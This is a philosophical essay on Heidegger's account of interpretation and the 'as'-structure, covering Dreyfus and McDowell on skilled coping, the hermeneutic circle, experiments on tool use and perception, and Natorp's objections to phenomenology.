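In section 33 Heidegger argues that a statement depends on an earlier act of taking something as something. Someone who says "The hammer is heavy" takes the hammer as heavy. It is natural to suppose that they do so by means of the sentence, and philosophers had usually looked for the "as" there.

Heidegger defines a statement as pointing something out in a way that gives it a definite character and communicates this to others (SZ 156). The speaker points out the hammer itself, not a mental picture of it, even if the hammer is in another room. Other people can pass the statement on without having seen the hammer.

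The derivation begins with a carpenter whose hammer is too heavy. He puts it down and reaches for another "without wasting words" (SZ 157), and putting it down is already his interpretation of it. If he says "Too heavy!", the remark is still part of the work.

When a carpenter or a logician asserts that the hammer has the property of heaviness, he stops treating it as a tool and treats it as a physical object, a change Heidegger works out more fully in section 69. The hammer was understood "as too heavy for this job" and is now understood only "as having weight", which no longer connects it with the nails, the boards and the house (SZ 158). Heidegger calls the first "as" hermeneutical and the second apophantical, after the Greek word for a statement.

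Most things people say lie between these extremes. Heidegger mentions reports on a situation, descriptions of a state of affairs and stories about something that happened. He thinks we distort such sentences if we treat them as if they were really theoretical statements. Logicians chose "The hammer is heavy" as their simplest case, but in his view it is a late product.

This is a convincing argument that taking something as something does not need a sentence. The carpenter changes hammers because his is too heavy, and if asked why, he can put into words what he had already understood. It doesn't follow that he could work this way without language, and Heidegger does not say that he could. He holds that discourse (*Rede*), the articulation of what we understand, is as basic as understanding itself (SZ 161). He also says that language "already hides in itself a developed way of conceiving"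 (SZ 157). Even when the carpenter works silently, the concepts he has as a speaker may affect how he handles his tools.

### Does skilled activity have an as-structure?

In section 32, Heidegger appears to hold that all ordinary seeing is seeing something as something. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, argues that Heidegger's most basic description of experience leaves out this "as". He relies on the lectures on logic that Heidegger gave in the winter of 1925–26. There Heidegger describes what is first given to us as the "for writing", the "for going in and out", the "for illuminating" and the "for sitting", rather than as a desk, a door, a lamp and a chair.

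Dreyfus connects this with what he calls coping, skilled everyday activity done without deliberation. An onlooker can correctly say that Dreyfus is using the door as a door. But when he is coping at his best, he writes, "I'm not experiencing the door at all". He is simply drawn to go out. He perceives things as things only when he steps back.

This is hard to accept as a reading of Heidegger. In section 32 he writes that any mere seeing of the ready-to-hand already "understands and interprets", and he warns readers not to overlook the "as" just because nobody has expressed it (SZ 149). He says much the same in the 1925–26 lectures, shortly after the lines that Dreyfus quotes: when we deal with things directly, we always take them as something, and the dealing is direct because the "as" stays implicit. On this account, a person who sits down takes the chair as something for sitting, so "for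 sitting" is not an alternative to the as-structure.

One point in Dreyfus's favour is that Heidegger ties the "as" to explicitness and interpretation, and Leung stresses that for Heidegger people do not have to interpret everything they understand. A carpenter may rely on the floor all day without ever interpreting it as a floor. If coping with a door were like standing on a floor, it might have no as-structure either.

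But someone who leaves a room has to steer towards the door, reach for the handle at the right height and pull instead of push. This takes circumspection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as constant perceptual monitoring of the whole setting. The entry is close to Dreyfus and quotes his lines about the door. It describes tools as affordances, things that offer possibilities for action. A fountain pen offers writing and so directs the writer to the paper, then to the desk and chair. On this description the writer does see the pen, though not as a separate object with properties.

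Part of the disagreement is about what an as-structure is. Dreyfus asks whether the person experiences the door as a door. Heidegger told his students that the structure belongs to the act of understanding and need not appear in what one understands. Both can be right, since people hurrying out of a room don't think "door" but still treat the door as something to go through, and would be astonished to find it painted on the wall. Dreyfus could reply that a blocked movement is enough to astonish them, even if they had not taken the door as anything beforehand. Settling this would require a reason to ascribe to an act a structure that the person performing it does not notice, and it is not obvious that a description of experience can supply one.

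In *Time and Being in Being and Time*, Dowding finds another exception to the as-structure in anxiety, which Heidegger describes as a state where familiar things lose all significance. Dowding argues that a person in this state still has the same sensory surroundings but can no longer tell one thing from another, so there is nothing to take as anything. He considers this form of access rarer than ordinary understanding but just as important to Heidegger's account. This goes against the common view that for Heidegger to be is to be intelligible. If Dowding is right, not all our access to the world is interpretation. But his example does not support the theory of raw sensations, because the world already made sense to the person before the anxiety began.

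### Dreyfus and McDowell

A similar question divided Dreyfus from the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that all human perception involves concepts. Dennis (2015), in *Mind, reason, and being-in-the-world*, traces their debate to Dreyfus's 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, "Overcoming the Myth of the Mental". According to a 2014 review in *Philosophy in Review*, Dreyfus accepted Wilfrid Sellars's attack on the "Myth of the Given", the idea that experience without concepts can justify beliefs. But he thought that philosophers had gone to the other extreme and now found rational thought everywhere in experience. The two men argued at a meeting in 2006 and in the journal *Inquiry*. Schear (2013) later published a new statement by each of them, along with thirteen other contributions, in *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*.

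McDowell calls an experience conceptual if the person could take up its content in a judgement, which does not require them to classify everything they see. Someone may see a shade of green they have no word for, but they can still remember it, look for it in a paint shop and judge that it would not suit the hall.

Dreyfus's case against McDowell rests mainly on how people become experts. Beginners follow rules. In a passage quoted in *Battle of Myths* (2019), Dreyfus says that assuming experts still follow them unconsciously is like assuming that a cyclist's training wheels have become invisible. He thinks that experts stop using the rules and develop a "more involved and situation-specific way of coping". The comparison explains his view well but cannot prove it, because we can see that the training wheels are gone but not whether an expert has stopped using rules, which is the point in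 dispute.

Dreyfus also uses two examples, which a review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses at length. In blitz chess, masters play good moves with apparently no time to think. The baseball player Chuck Knoblauch lost his ability to make routine throws, and Dreyfus thinks this happened because he started thinking about them. McDowell replies that even when Knoblauch was playing well, he knew what he was doing and why, since he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. A chess master can likewise explain a move afterwards.

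The reviewer finds this reply too easy. "I was trying to get him out" is true of every such throw, good or bad, and doesn't explain why Knoblauch threw at that moment and in that way. If Dreyfus is right, Knoblauch was never able to think about whatever guided the throw, and a fuller explanation would be a reconstruction.

Schear's own chapter shows how radical Dreyfus's account of full absorption is. To judge or to act for a reason, a person needs something definite to think about, such as the streetcar they are trying to catch. Jean-Paul Sartre described running after a streetcar as an experience in which the self disappears but the streetcar remains. In Dreyfus's account the streetcar disappears too, leaving only a pull in one direction. McDowell can accept Sartre's description, but if experience is ever as Dreyfus describes, McDowell is wrong about it, because such experience offers nothing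 to take up in a judgement.

Other contributors doubt whether Dreyfus describes skill correctly. Dan Zahavi argues that people absorbed in an activity remain implicitly aware of themselves. Barbara Montero, a philosopher with experience as a ballet dancer, denies that experts work best without thinking. Dancers she knows deliberate about how to respond to the music, and some whisper instructions to themselves, such as "stretch-lift-whoosh". She also notes that Knoblauch never claimed that thinking caused his trouble.

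The evidence about experts is mixed, and the reviewer complains that both sides made little use of it. Highly experienced pilots seem to analyse situations more than pilots with less experience do, which counts against Dreyfus. But many cricket batsmen believe that they keep their eye on the ball, and experiments have shown that they do not, which counts against the assumption that experts generally know what they are doing. Taylor Carman points to conversation, where people respond to tempo and mood in ways they would find very hard to put into words.

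Much therefore depends on how strictly one takes "conceptual". If it means only that people can afterwards say something true about what they were doing, McDowell's view is compatible with nearly all of these cases. If it means that they can put into a judgement everything that guides their skill, the cricketers and Carman's conversations are good reasons to reject his view. Bergamin's *In the Beginning was the Word* (2016) takes a middle position. He argues that language structures human perception, so that we directly see things in terms of complex concepts, but that we also share a non-conceptual awareness with other animals.

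Heidegger does not clearly support either side. He says that intuition and thinking are both "derivatives of understanding, and already rather remote ones" (SZ 147). This rules out both a layer of raw experience to which concepts are later applied and the view that perception is a kind of judgement. McDowell could accept both points, because he holds only that perception can supply the content of judgements. Robert Pippin defends a similar view in Schear's collection, that engaged perception can be conceptual without being a judgement. Heidegger's account of fore-conception in section 32 gives some support to this reading. Dreyfus, however, can point to Heidegger's many descriptions of people absorbed in their work.

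### Can anything correct an interpretation?

If we always bring presuppositions to what we perceive, it may seem that no experience could show them wrong. Inwood (1998) asks in *Hermeneutics* whether interpretation then becomes arbitrary, or at least endlessly open to revision.

An example of Sheehan's shows that the simplest form of this worry is mistaken. Someone walking through a forest at twilight takes a shape ahead for a deer. They come closer, the shape doesn't move, and they realise that it is a bush. They go straight from one interpretation to another, and never have an uninterpreted sensation to check the first one against. But the change isn't arbitrary. They discover the mistake because they presuppose that a deer would run away, and they correct it before making any statement.

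The worry is more serious for historians, whose subject cannot react to them. Heidegger himself says that anyone who interprets something must already have understood it, yet a proof may not assume what it has to show (SZ 152). By the rules of logic, the interpreter is going in a circle. Many historians of his time accepted this as a defect and wished that history could be as independent of the observer as natural science was supposed to be.

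Heidegger rejects both the wish to avoid the circle and the diagnosis that it is a flaw, because the circle belongs to the way Dasein understands anything and nobody can step out of it. He says the task is to enter it "in the right way" (SZ 153), which requires interpreters to work out their fore-having, fore-sight and fore-conception from "the things themselves" and not let "fancies and popular conceptions" supply them. He adds that mathematics is "not more rigorous than historiology, but only narrower", because it rests on a smaller range of presuppositions.

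In *Truth and Method* (1960), Heidegger's student Hans-Georg Gadamer built a theory of reading on this passage. He says readers project a meaning for a whole text as soon as some first meaning emerges, and revise it as they read on. They can find mistakes this way, because a later chapter can contradict their guess about the whole. Gadamer also defended prejudice, in the literal sense of judging beforehand, and argued that belonging to a tradition is a condition of understanding.

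Leung thinks that Gadamer changed Heidegger's idea. For Heidegger, even a final interpretation has a fore-structure, so the fore-structure is not a first guess awaiting revision. Heidegger's circle runs between what we already understand and our interpretation of it, while Gadamer's runs between the parts of a text and the whole. The two also disagree about tradition. Heidegger says that it "blocks our access" to the sources of our concepts (SZ 21), so he would not see belonging to one as a help. Leung also accuses Gadamer of using the same word, *Vorurteil*, for the fore-structure, for provisional judgements and for prejudice in the ordinary sense. Showing that we need the first two does not justify the third.

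This leaves the question of how to tell a good presupposition from a bad one. Leung concedes that *Being and Time* does not explain in any detail how to work out a fore-structure from the things themselves. This is a central criticism in Westerlund's *Heidegger and the Problem of Phenomenality* (2014). Westerlund argues that if our historical situation determines in advance what can show up for us, Heidegger needs a way to distinguish historical prejudice from genuine insight, but doesn't have one. In practice, according to Westerlund, Heidegger relied on Husserl's method of looking at what experience gives and describing it. Yet Heidegger's own theory casts doubt on whether anyone can look without already interpreting.

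The charge is fair, though Heidegger does explain, in part, where bad presuppositions come from. In section 35 he describes idle talk (*Gerede*), in which people pass on a claim without ever having dealt with what it is about, until it holds "because one says so" (SZ 168). Dowding finds the same concern in Heidegger's remarks on "free-floating" statements, which have lost touch with their subject matter. This suggests a partial test of going back to the thing to see whether the claim still makes sense. The test works well for claims about hammers, which anyone can pick up, but much less well for philosophical claims about everyday experience, because Heidegger and his opponents all believe they have gone back to it. Heidegger also writes that readers' average understanding "will never be able to decide" how much an author has won from the sources and how much is gossip (SZ 169).

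## Do experiments support the claims about tools and perception?

Experiments might help where Heidegger and his critics disagree about everyday experience, because a researcher can track a hand or time a response without first deciding whose description of experience is correct. But Heidegger did not make psychological predictions, so researchers have to derive them from what he wrote. If a prediction fails, the derivation may be wrong rather than Heidegger's account.

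Researchers have mostly tested Heidegger's claim that a tool goes unnoticed while it works and becomes conspicuous when it fails. Others, usually without him in mind, have tested whether people see what a thing is, or what it is for, before they see its shape and colour.

### A faulty mouse

In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) searched a database of psychology articles and found no laboratory work on Heidegger. They conceded that nobody can test his concepts directly but thought they could test a consequence of them.

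The experiment used a simple video game. The player moves a green dot with a computer mouse, and a blue dot runs away from it, as a sheep runs from a dog. The player has to keep the blue dot near the centre of a pen. The blue dot also jitters at random, so the player has to keep correcting its position. Each round lasts a minute. About halfway through, the green dot starts jumping around its correct position, and a few seconds later the mouse works normally again. The player counts backwards aloud in threes throughout the round.

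The researchers expected players to count more slowly when the mouse malfunctioned, because players would then have to attend to the mouse as well as the blue dot, and attention is limited. They tested this on thirteen people, with a fault lasting six seconds. They excluded two who let the blue dot escape and two who stopped counting when the fault began and never resumed. The remaining nine counted at about the same rate before and after the fault, and far more slowly during it. *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality* (Nie, Dotov and Chemero, 2011) later described the rate during the fault as close to zero.

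Heidegger's description would lead us to expect this, but so would the fact that the game suddenly got harder. Dotov and colleagues admit that they tracked attention only indirectly and that other explanations are possible. A useful control would have been to make the blue dot jump about for six seconds while the mouse worked perfectly. If players had slowed down just as much, the result would not have been specific to tools.

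### Pink noise in the hand

In the other, more ambitious experiment, six students each played six rounds with a marker on one finger while a motion-tracking system recorded the hand's movement. The fault lasted three seconds. The researchers wanted to know whether small irregularities in the movement had a pattern over time and whether the fault disturbed it.

Their method was detrended fluctuation analysis. One takes the series of accelerations of the hand, subtracts the average and adds up the remainders one after another, which gives a wandering line *y*. One then cuts this line into windows of *n* measurements, fits a straight line inside each window, and works out how far the wandering line typically strays from the straight ones:

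F(n) = √( (1/N) Σ [y(k) − yₙ(k)]² )

Here *y(k)* is the running total at measurement *k*, *yₙ(k)* is the fitted line at the same point, and *N* is the number of measurements. Researchers repeat the calculation with windows of many sizes. If the series has the same kind of pattern at every scale, F(n) grows in proportion to n^α, where α is the scaling exponent.

If each measurement is independent of the others, like coin tosses, α is 0.5, and a window four times as long only doubles F(n). This is white noise. If α is 1, a window four times as long makes F(n) four times as large, and each movement is still correlated with movements long before it. This is pink noise, or 1/f noise. In *Dynamics, Data, and Noise in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chemero places it halfway between white noise and a random walk, in which each step starts from where the last one ended.

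Pink noise turns up in healthy heartbeats, in walking and in many laboratory tasks. In 2003 the psychologists Guy Van Orden, John Holden and Michael Turvey argued that it indicates an *interaction-dominant* system, one whose parts influence one another so strongly that no part has a fixed job. A small disturbance anywhere in such a system affects the rest of it for some time. Chemero contrasts this with a computer-controlled welding arm, where a weld that misses by a few millimetres has no effect on the next. Dotov and colleagues therefore predicted that pink noise would appear while the mouse worked, as a sign that hand and mouse formed a single system, and would disappear during the fault.

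The exponent was clearly above 0.5 before and after the fault. During the fault it fell but remained, by the researchers' account, barely above the level of white noise. They had hoped it would fall all the way to that level. They argue that a partial drop fits Heidegger's account equally well, because a malfunctioning tool is still a tool. This argument is faithful to *Being and Time*, but if a complete loss would also have confirmed the theory, the partial drop is weaker evidence for it.

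The size of the drop is also hard to interpret because the researchers calculated the exponent over five-second stretches. Every stretch that included the three-second fault also included at least two seconds of normal play, so the real drop may have been larger than the one they measured. But five seconds is a short time over which to establish long memory.

A more serious problem is that the program created the fault by adding random jumps to the pointer. A player who chases random jumps is likely to move more randomly, however he or she experiences the mouse. Here too, the right comparison would have been random jumps in the blue dot.

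### Later tests of tools in use

By 2011 the same researchers had accepted that pink noise alone was not enough to show that a system is interaction-dominant, and they reanalyzed their recordings with a finer method. In some series, small and large fluctuations grow with the size of the window at different rates, so the series does not have a single exponent. Such a series is *multifractal*, and the spread of its exponents measures how varied its pattern is. Other researchers had argued that multifractality is better evidence of strong interaction than pink noise.

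The average spread was 0.236 before the fault, 0.202 in the section containing it and 0.199 afterwards. Nie and colleagues expected the narrowing but not the failure to recover, and they suggest that the fault had tired the players. Yet the exponent from the earlier analysis and the counting rate had both recovered quickly. If a narrow spread means that the mouse has dropped out of the system, the mouse stayed out while people were playing normally again. Every round also had a fault in the middle, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fault from the effect of having played for thirty seconds. Nie and colleagues found no change from one round to the next, but that does not rule out a change within each round.

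The most interesting result comes from Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017), *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*. A stronger fault made people play worse but remember features irrelevant to the task better, and a second experiment replicated this. If the fault had only left people with less attention to spare, we would expect them to remember irrelevant features less well. The result fits Heidegger's view that a breakdown makes people notice the wider setting. However, irrelevant features of a game are a poor substitute for the wider setting of a workshop, and surprise might improve memory for whatever was on the screen. Still, this result is harder to explain away than the slower counting.

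The title of the 2017 paper is an overstatement, because Heidegger would call a faulty mouse unready-to-hand, not present-at-hand. The paper reports that the transition need not cause stress. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), however, write in *The Over-Extended Mind?* that the same research programme found higher heart rate, respiration and skin response at the moment of failure. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper's account.

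*Measuring readiness-to-hand through differences in attention to the task* (Alzayat, Hancock and Nacenta, 2017) reports an experiment in which people rotated an object with a tool while responding to signals that appeared either near the hand or near the object. They paid more attention to the task than to the tool, whether the tool was physical or virtual. This fits Heidegger's description of tool use, but people may have attended to the object only because that is where they could see whether they were succeeding.

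In *Multifractal Mice* (2022), Dan Bennett, Anne Roudaut and Oussama Metatla reported larger versions of the mouse study, with 48 and 30 people. They replicated earlier results and found that the multifractal pattern of the movements also correlated with skill and engagement in the task, both during breakdowns and in ordinary play. The replication makes it unlikely that the original finding, from six students, was due to chance. The correlations show that the measure responds to several things at once.

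### Do person and tool form one system?

Dotov and colleagues also took their results to support a hypothesis that Heidegger never drew from his own work. This is *extended cognition*, the idea that a person's cognitive system can include things outside the body, such as a computer mouse.

The argument has two steps, and critics have attacked both. The first infers an interaction-dominant system from pink noise. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and other psychologists have shown in simulations that systems made of separate components can produce pink noise too. Chemero replies that such systems are "carefully gerrymandered" and correspond to nothing known about bodies or brains, and he calls the step "an inference to the only explanation". He is too confident, because the economist Clive Granger showed in 1980 that adding up many simple processes that don't influence one another can produce long memory,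 provided that some fade quickly and others slowly. A moving arm involves muscles, reflexes, eye movements and decisions that run at different speeds, so this model of it is not far-fetched. Nie and colleagues also point out that a limb's mass alone makes its movements at one moment resemble those a moment later.

It is unclear what the multifractal measure tracks, though it was supposed to avoid these problems. In *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022) had 74 students play a herding game, about half with a mouse and the rest with a bare hand tracked by cameras. The two groups scored equally well and did not differ in the ordinary scaling exponent, as one would hope if a working mouse is as unobtrusive as one's own hand. However, the multifractal spread was wider with the mouse.

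Pratviel and colleagues infer that the mouse adds new interactions to the system. But if the spread measured how well an object had become part of the player, it should have been greatest for the hand, since nothing could be more a part of a person. There is also a mechanical explanation, since the sensor was inside the mouse for one group and on the back of the hand for the other. Pratviel and colleagues then compared each recording with artificial versions from which they had removed interactions between time scales. By this test, 98 per cent of the recordings made with the mouse and 97 per cent of those made with the hand were interactive. Because recordings made without a tool also pass, the test cannot show that a tool has joined the system. The researchers concede that the link between their measure and the use of tools is "hardly testable" at present.

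Other work suggests that these patterns mainly reflect how well a person has mastered a movement. Ramos and Miranda (2026), in *Multifractality of human upper-limb velocity tracks motor optimization via hand dominance experiment*, recorded left- and right-handed people writing with each hand. A statistical model using only the multifractal pattern could tell the dominant hand from the other with an accuracy score of up to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both hands are part of the writer, so this difference seems to reflect skill rather than whether something is part of the person. Nguyen (2019), in a thesis at Arizona State University, found that the scaling exponent changed as people's tapping got worse under delayed visual feedback, and he described what such patterns imply about the underlying system as an open question. These findings fit the view that skill is a distinctive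 way of dealing with things, but they give no reason to think the mouse is part of the mind.

Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, studied tool use without a breakdown. People stood 76 centimetres from a doorway whose width varied between 40 and 75 centimetres and judged whether they could walk through it without turning their shoulders. They judged by sight, or blindfolded with either a wooden rod or the Enactive Torch, a hand-held device that vibrates more strongly at the wrist when a surface is near. They were as accurate with the tools as by sight, although they felt less sure of themselves. Favela and colleagues analysed the movements of nineteen participants and found patterns that were similar across scales with both tools, whatever the width of the doorway.

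They treat such patterns as a sign of a healthy single system and offer them as only part of the case. But they did not record the same people's movements when searching with an empty hand, so the arm alone may produce the pattern. The tools were also new to the participants, who had no experience even with crutches or canes. A pattern that appears when people hesitantly try out a strange device is not a good indicator of the familiar, unnoticed use that Heidegger described.

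The second step is to infer that a single system is a single *cognitive* system. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), object that a thing can interact closely with a cognitive process without being part of it. Two pendulum clocks on the same wall may fall into step and behave as one system, but this does not make the wall part of a clock. The objection is sound for the mouse experiments, which measure only interaction. It does not apply to Heidegger's claim that the hammer withdraws, which is about how things show up, not where the mind ends.

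### Does meaning come before features?

Heidegger's claim that seeing a mere shape takes special effort is about experience, which experimenters can't observe directly. But they can measure how long a picture must be shown for people to answer different questions about it.

In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked viewers whether each contained an animal. Most answers were right, and electrical signals from the scalp differed between pictures with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds. Whatever processing happens before then, viewers have little time to notice a bare shape and wonder what it is.

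Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher (2005) made a more direct comparison by asking some viewers only whether a picture contained an object, and others what kind of object it was. People could name the kind after as brief a glimpse as they needed to detect the object, although finer distinctions within a kind took longer. The paper's title, *As Soon as You Know It Is There, You Know What It Is*, closely matches Heidegger's view. But Michael Mack and colleagues showed in 2008 that when pictures are upside down or degraded, people can tell that something is there before they can tell what it is. So detecting a thing does not depend on recognising it, even if the two usually happen together.

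The results of *What Do We Perceive in a Glance of a Real-World Scene?* (Li Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2007) fit Heidegger's account less well. The researchers showed 22 people grey photographs for between 27 and 500 milliseconds, each followed by a pattern that cut off further processing, and asked them to write down what they had seen. People consistently reported shading and shape at shorter exposures than they reported objects and settings. In the briefest glimpses, people seem to see features without much meaning.

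A defender of Heidegger could reply that seeing a photograph for a thirtieth of a second is very different from seeing in everyday life. This is a fair point about ordinary seeing, which was Heidegger's subject. A defender could also reply that someone who reports "something dark on the left" has still seen it as something. This reply protects the claim that all seeing has an as-structure, but weakens it. If a dark patch is enough, then a psychologist who believes that people see features first can accept the claim, and it implies nothing about how we see doors or tables.

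The same method has also produced evidence on the other side. *The Briefest of Glances* (Michelle Greene and Aude Oliva, 2009) found that people needed a shorter glimpse to judge whether a scene was a large space, or one they could move through, than to judge whether it was a mountain or a lake. Apparently people can see what they could do in a place without first knowing what kind of place it is. This is closer to Dreyfus's version, in which a door first solicits going out, than to the idea that people first take it as a door. However, some of the judgements that needed only a short glimpse were about size and openness, which have no special connection with use. The length of the glimpse also measures how much information a judgement needs, and viewers may not become aware of things in that order.

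### Seeing what things are for

If people understand their surroundings through use, they should also sort them by use. Greene and colleagues tested this in *Visual Scenes Are Categorized by Function* (2016). In about five million trials, people judged whether two photographs showed the same kind of place. In another 1.4 million, people matched places with activities from the American Time Use Survey. Shared activities best predicted which places people grouped together, with a correlation of 0.50, about two-thirds of the highest that the data allowed. Visual features from a neural network came next at 0.39, followed by the objects in the scene at 0.33 and the similarity of the words for the places at 0.27.

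This is good evidence that what people do in a kitchen, rather than a fixed set of objects, makes it a kitchen. But the participants were judging categories, and people made up many of those categories, such as "bar" or "classroom", to distinguish activities. The experiment shows how people classify places they have already recognised, but not whether they see a place's use first.

Brain imaging bears on this more directly, with mixed results. Iris Groen, Greene and others (2018) chose photographs for which function, objects and visual features were as unrelated as possible. Function again helped to explain which scenes people judged similar, but it did not help to explain activity in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to scenes. Visual features explained that activity better. One could conclude that people see the features first and work out the function afterwards, much as Heidegger's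 opponents suppose.

In *Representation of Locomotive Action Affordances in Human Behavior, Brains, and Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Clemens Bartnik and colleagues, also working with Groen, used a narrower notion of use and reached a different result. They asked people which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming or climbing, a place allowed. Activity in the scene-selective cortex reflected these possibilities, whatever people were doing in the scanner. The objects, materials or type of place in the picture did not fully explain the effect. Artificial neural networks trained to recognise objects or scenes matched people's judgements of these possibilities less well than their judgements about objects. Training the networks on the possibilities themselves improved the match, but no network fully matched people's judgements.

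The contrast between the two studies suggests that the visual cortex registers whether one can walk somewhere but not whether one can hold a meeting there. This partly supports Heidegger. It is less helpful to Dreyfus, who held that skilled activity needs no representations, since the paper's title says that the brain has them. But "representation" in brain imaging often means little more than a pattern of activity that varies with something outside the brain. Dreyfus could accept such patterns and still deny that people consult an internal description. Brain scans of this type are also too slow to show whether possibilities for action come before or after features.

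Evidence from experiments with pictures of tools is less secure. Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis (1998) asked people to press a button with the left or right hand to show whether a household object was upright or upside down. They pressed faster when the handle was on the same side as the responding hand, as if seeing the handle had prepared them to grasp it. Robert Proctor and James Miles argued in a 2014 review for a simpler explanation, that people respond faster on the side where an object sticks out, whatever the object is.

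More striking evidence comes from a man with brain damage whom Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch described in 2001. He often failed to notice things on one side. He had trouble finding an object when they gave him its name or colour, but did better when they asked him to find something to drink from. Turning the handle away from him reduced the advantage. One patient cannot show that use comes first for everyone else, but his case does count against the view that people can find out a thing's use only by first identifying it.

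### Does knowledge change what people see?

If every interpretation has a fore-structure, as Heidegger thought, then what people know should affect what they see. Many psychologists have reported such effects. In 1999 Mukul Bhalla and Dennis Proffitt found that people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper, and later studies reported that doorways look narrower to people holding a wide rod.

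Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl criticized this whole literature in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016). They argue that the reported effects arise from a few mistakes, such as confusing what people see with what they judge, or letting them guess what the experimenter wants. For example, people wearing a heavy backpack had been found to judge a hill to be steeper, but Frank Durgin and colleagues found no such effect among people who were told that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles. The others had apparently guessed the purpose of the study and adjusted their answers to fit it.

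In the original doorway study, people holding the rod showed how wide the doorway looked by having someone adjust a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl replaced the tape with a second doorway. If the rod made doorways look narrower, it would affect both doorways equally, and the two distortions would cancel out. People still made the second doorway narrower, so the rod must have affected their answers and not their eyesight.

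Firestone and Scholl's critics accept many of their corrections but not their general conclusion. Gary Lupyan objected that they set aside real effects by calling them "just" attention or "just" recognition. His experiments with Emily Ward (2013) are better evidence than the backpack findings. Lupyan and Ward hid a picture from awareness by showing it to one eye while flashing patterns at the other. People were more likely to notice that there was a picture if they had just heard its name, such as "pumpkin".

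The decision to set recognition aside matters most for Heidegger's claim. He claimed that people see hills, doors and hammers, which is ordinarily called recognition, not that a tired person sees a steeper hill. Firestone and Scholl could be right that a passing belief or wish never alters how things look, and years of living among doors could still affect what a person sees in one. They reject the view that a person's current thoughts alter perception, but the fore-structure consists mostly of what has long been familiar.

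Two-tone pictures come closest to testing this directly. Researchers reduce a photograph to patches of black and white, and most people can't tell what the result shows. After a brief look at the original photograph, they see a face or a dog in the same patches and usually cannot stop seeing it. Po-Jang Hsieh, Edward Vul and Nancy Kanwisher reported in 2010 that activity in the early visual cortex also changes, becoming more like the response to the original photograph.

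This supports Heidegger's view that prior understanding shapes seeing, but it goes against his claim that we perceive meaningful things first. With a two-tone picture, people see the patches first and the dog later. He could answer that they were looking for something from the start, and saw the patches as a picture they could not yet make out. That is probably true of people in a laboratory, who know that the pictures experimenters show them usually depict something.

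## Can experience be described without being changed?

Experimenters can test some consequences of Heidegger's descriptions, but the descriptions come from people attending to their own experience, and attending to it may change it. For example, a carpenter who tries to observe how little he notices his hammer will start noticing it.

The German philosopher Paul Natorp (1854–1924) developed this worry into a case against phenomenology. He taught at Marburg and belonged to a neo-Kantian school that held that thought constructs the objects of knowledge according to laws rather than simply finding them. He corresponded with Husserl from 1894 until his death. In 1919 Heidegger told his students at Freiburg that only Natorp had so far raised scientifically noteworthy objections to phenomenology.

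### Natorp's two objections

Natorp made both objections in his *Allgemeine Psychologie* (General Psychology) of 1912, and Zahavi (2007) sets them out in *A Question of Method*. One concerns reflection, which means turning from a thing to one's own experience of it. A traveller who is angry about a late train is attending to the clock and the empty platform. If she begins to examine her anger, she attends mainly to the anger and less to the train. Natorp thinks that something like this always happens. He holds that an experience is somebody's awareness of an object, so a person who becomes aware of her own experience turns it into an object, and she still does not observe the awareness she is now using to examine it. Cazzanelli (2020), in *The Relevance of Natorp's Criticism of Husserl to the Hermeneutical Transformation*, quotes his harsher image of a researcher who "kills subjectivity to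 dissect it" and takes the dissection for the life of the soul.

The other objection is that words are general. Even if the traveller could observe her anger without disturbing it, she would have to describe it with a word like "annoyed", which applies to countless people at countless stations. When she uses the word, she places her experience under a concept, much as a botanist assigns a plant to a species, and leaves out whatever made it this particular experience. Natorp concluded that description turns experience into an object just as theory does.

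These objections matter less to someone who uses reports of experience as one source among several. A psychologist, for example, can ask what produced a report, just as they would with a reaction time. Heidegger needs more from descriptions of experience, because he claims that detached knowing is a "founded mode", which grows out of an involvement that comes before any theory. If people can reach that involvement only by theorising about it, they can never compare it with detached knowing, and his claim becomes one more product of that kind of knowing.

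Natorp proposed a way of approaching experience, which he called reconstruction. Science starts from appearances and works towards laws. He thought psychology should work in the opposite direction, from the finished objects of science, morality and art back to the experience from which people constructed them. He accepted that this method would never fully recover that experience.

Heidegger's criticism of this method is convincing. Since Natorp denies that anyone has access to experience before analysing it, he has no way to check whether his reconstruction is right. Cazzanelli compares him to a builder restoring a collapsed house without the plans. But the criticism shows only that Natorp's remedy fails, and phenomenology could still face the problem he described.

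### Could Husserl already answer him?

In section 79 of his *Ideas* (1913), Husserl replied to the psychologist Henry Watt, who had said that nobody can know experience as it is before self-observation alters it. Husserl argued that if Watt says reflection changes experience, he must know something about unreflected experience, and he can have learned this only through the reflection he doubts. Masís (2023), in *The muddled concept of life*, thinks that this reply works equally well against Natorp.

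Natorp read this argument but did not change his position. Cazzanelli reports that he accepted it as correct but said it made the reliability of reflection a necessary hypothesis, which still had to be confirmed in use.

Natorp has the stronger argument here. Someone who understands heat knows that a cold thermometer slightly cools a thimble of hot water, even though she has never measured the water undisturbed. A sceptic could suspect for similar reasons that reflection changes experience, for example because attention is limited and looking inward uses some of it. Husserl's argument works against a sceptic who claims to have observed the change, but not against one who has general reasons to expect it.

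Husserl also seems to have learned from his critic Natorp. According to *Reconstruction and Reduction*, Natorp's method helped Husserl see that phenomenology did not have to rely on direct intuition alone. Heidegger kept intuition and tried to do without reflection.

### The lectern

Heidegger gave his answer in lectures at Freiburg in early 1919. They are published in volume 56/57 of his collected works (GA, for *Gesamtausgabe*) and in English in *Towards the Definition of Philosophy* (2000). Before he discusses Natorp, he asks the students to recall how they have just come into the lecture room at the usual hour and gone to their usual places. He came in too, and saw the lectern.

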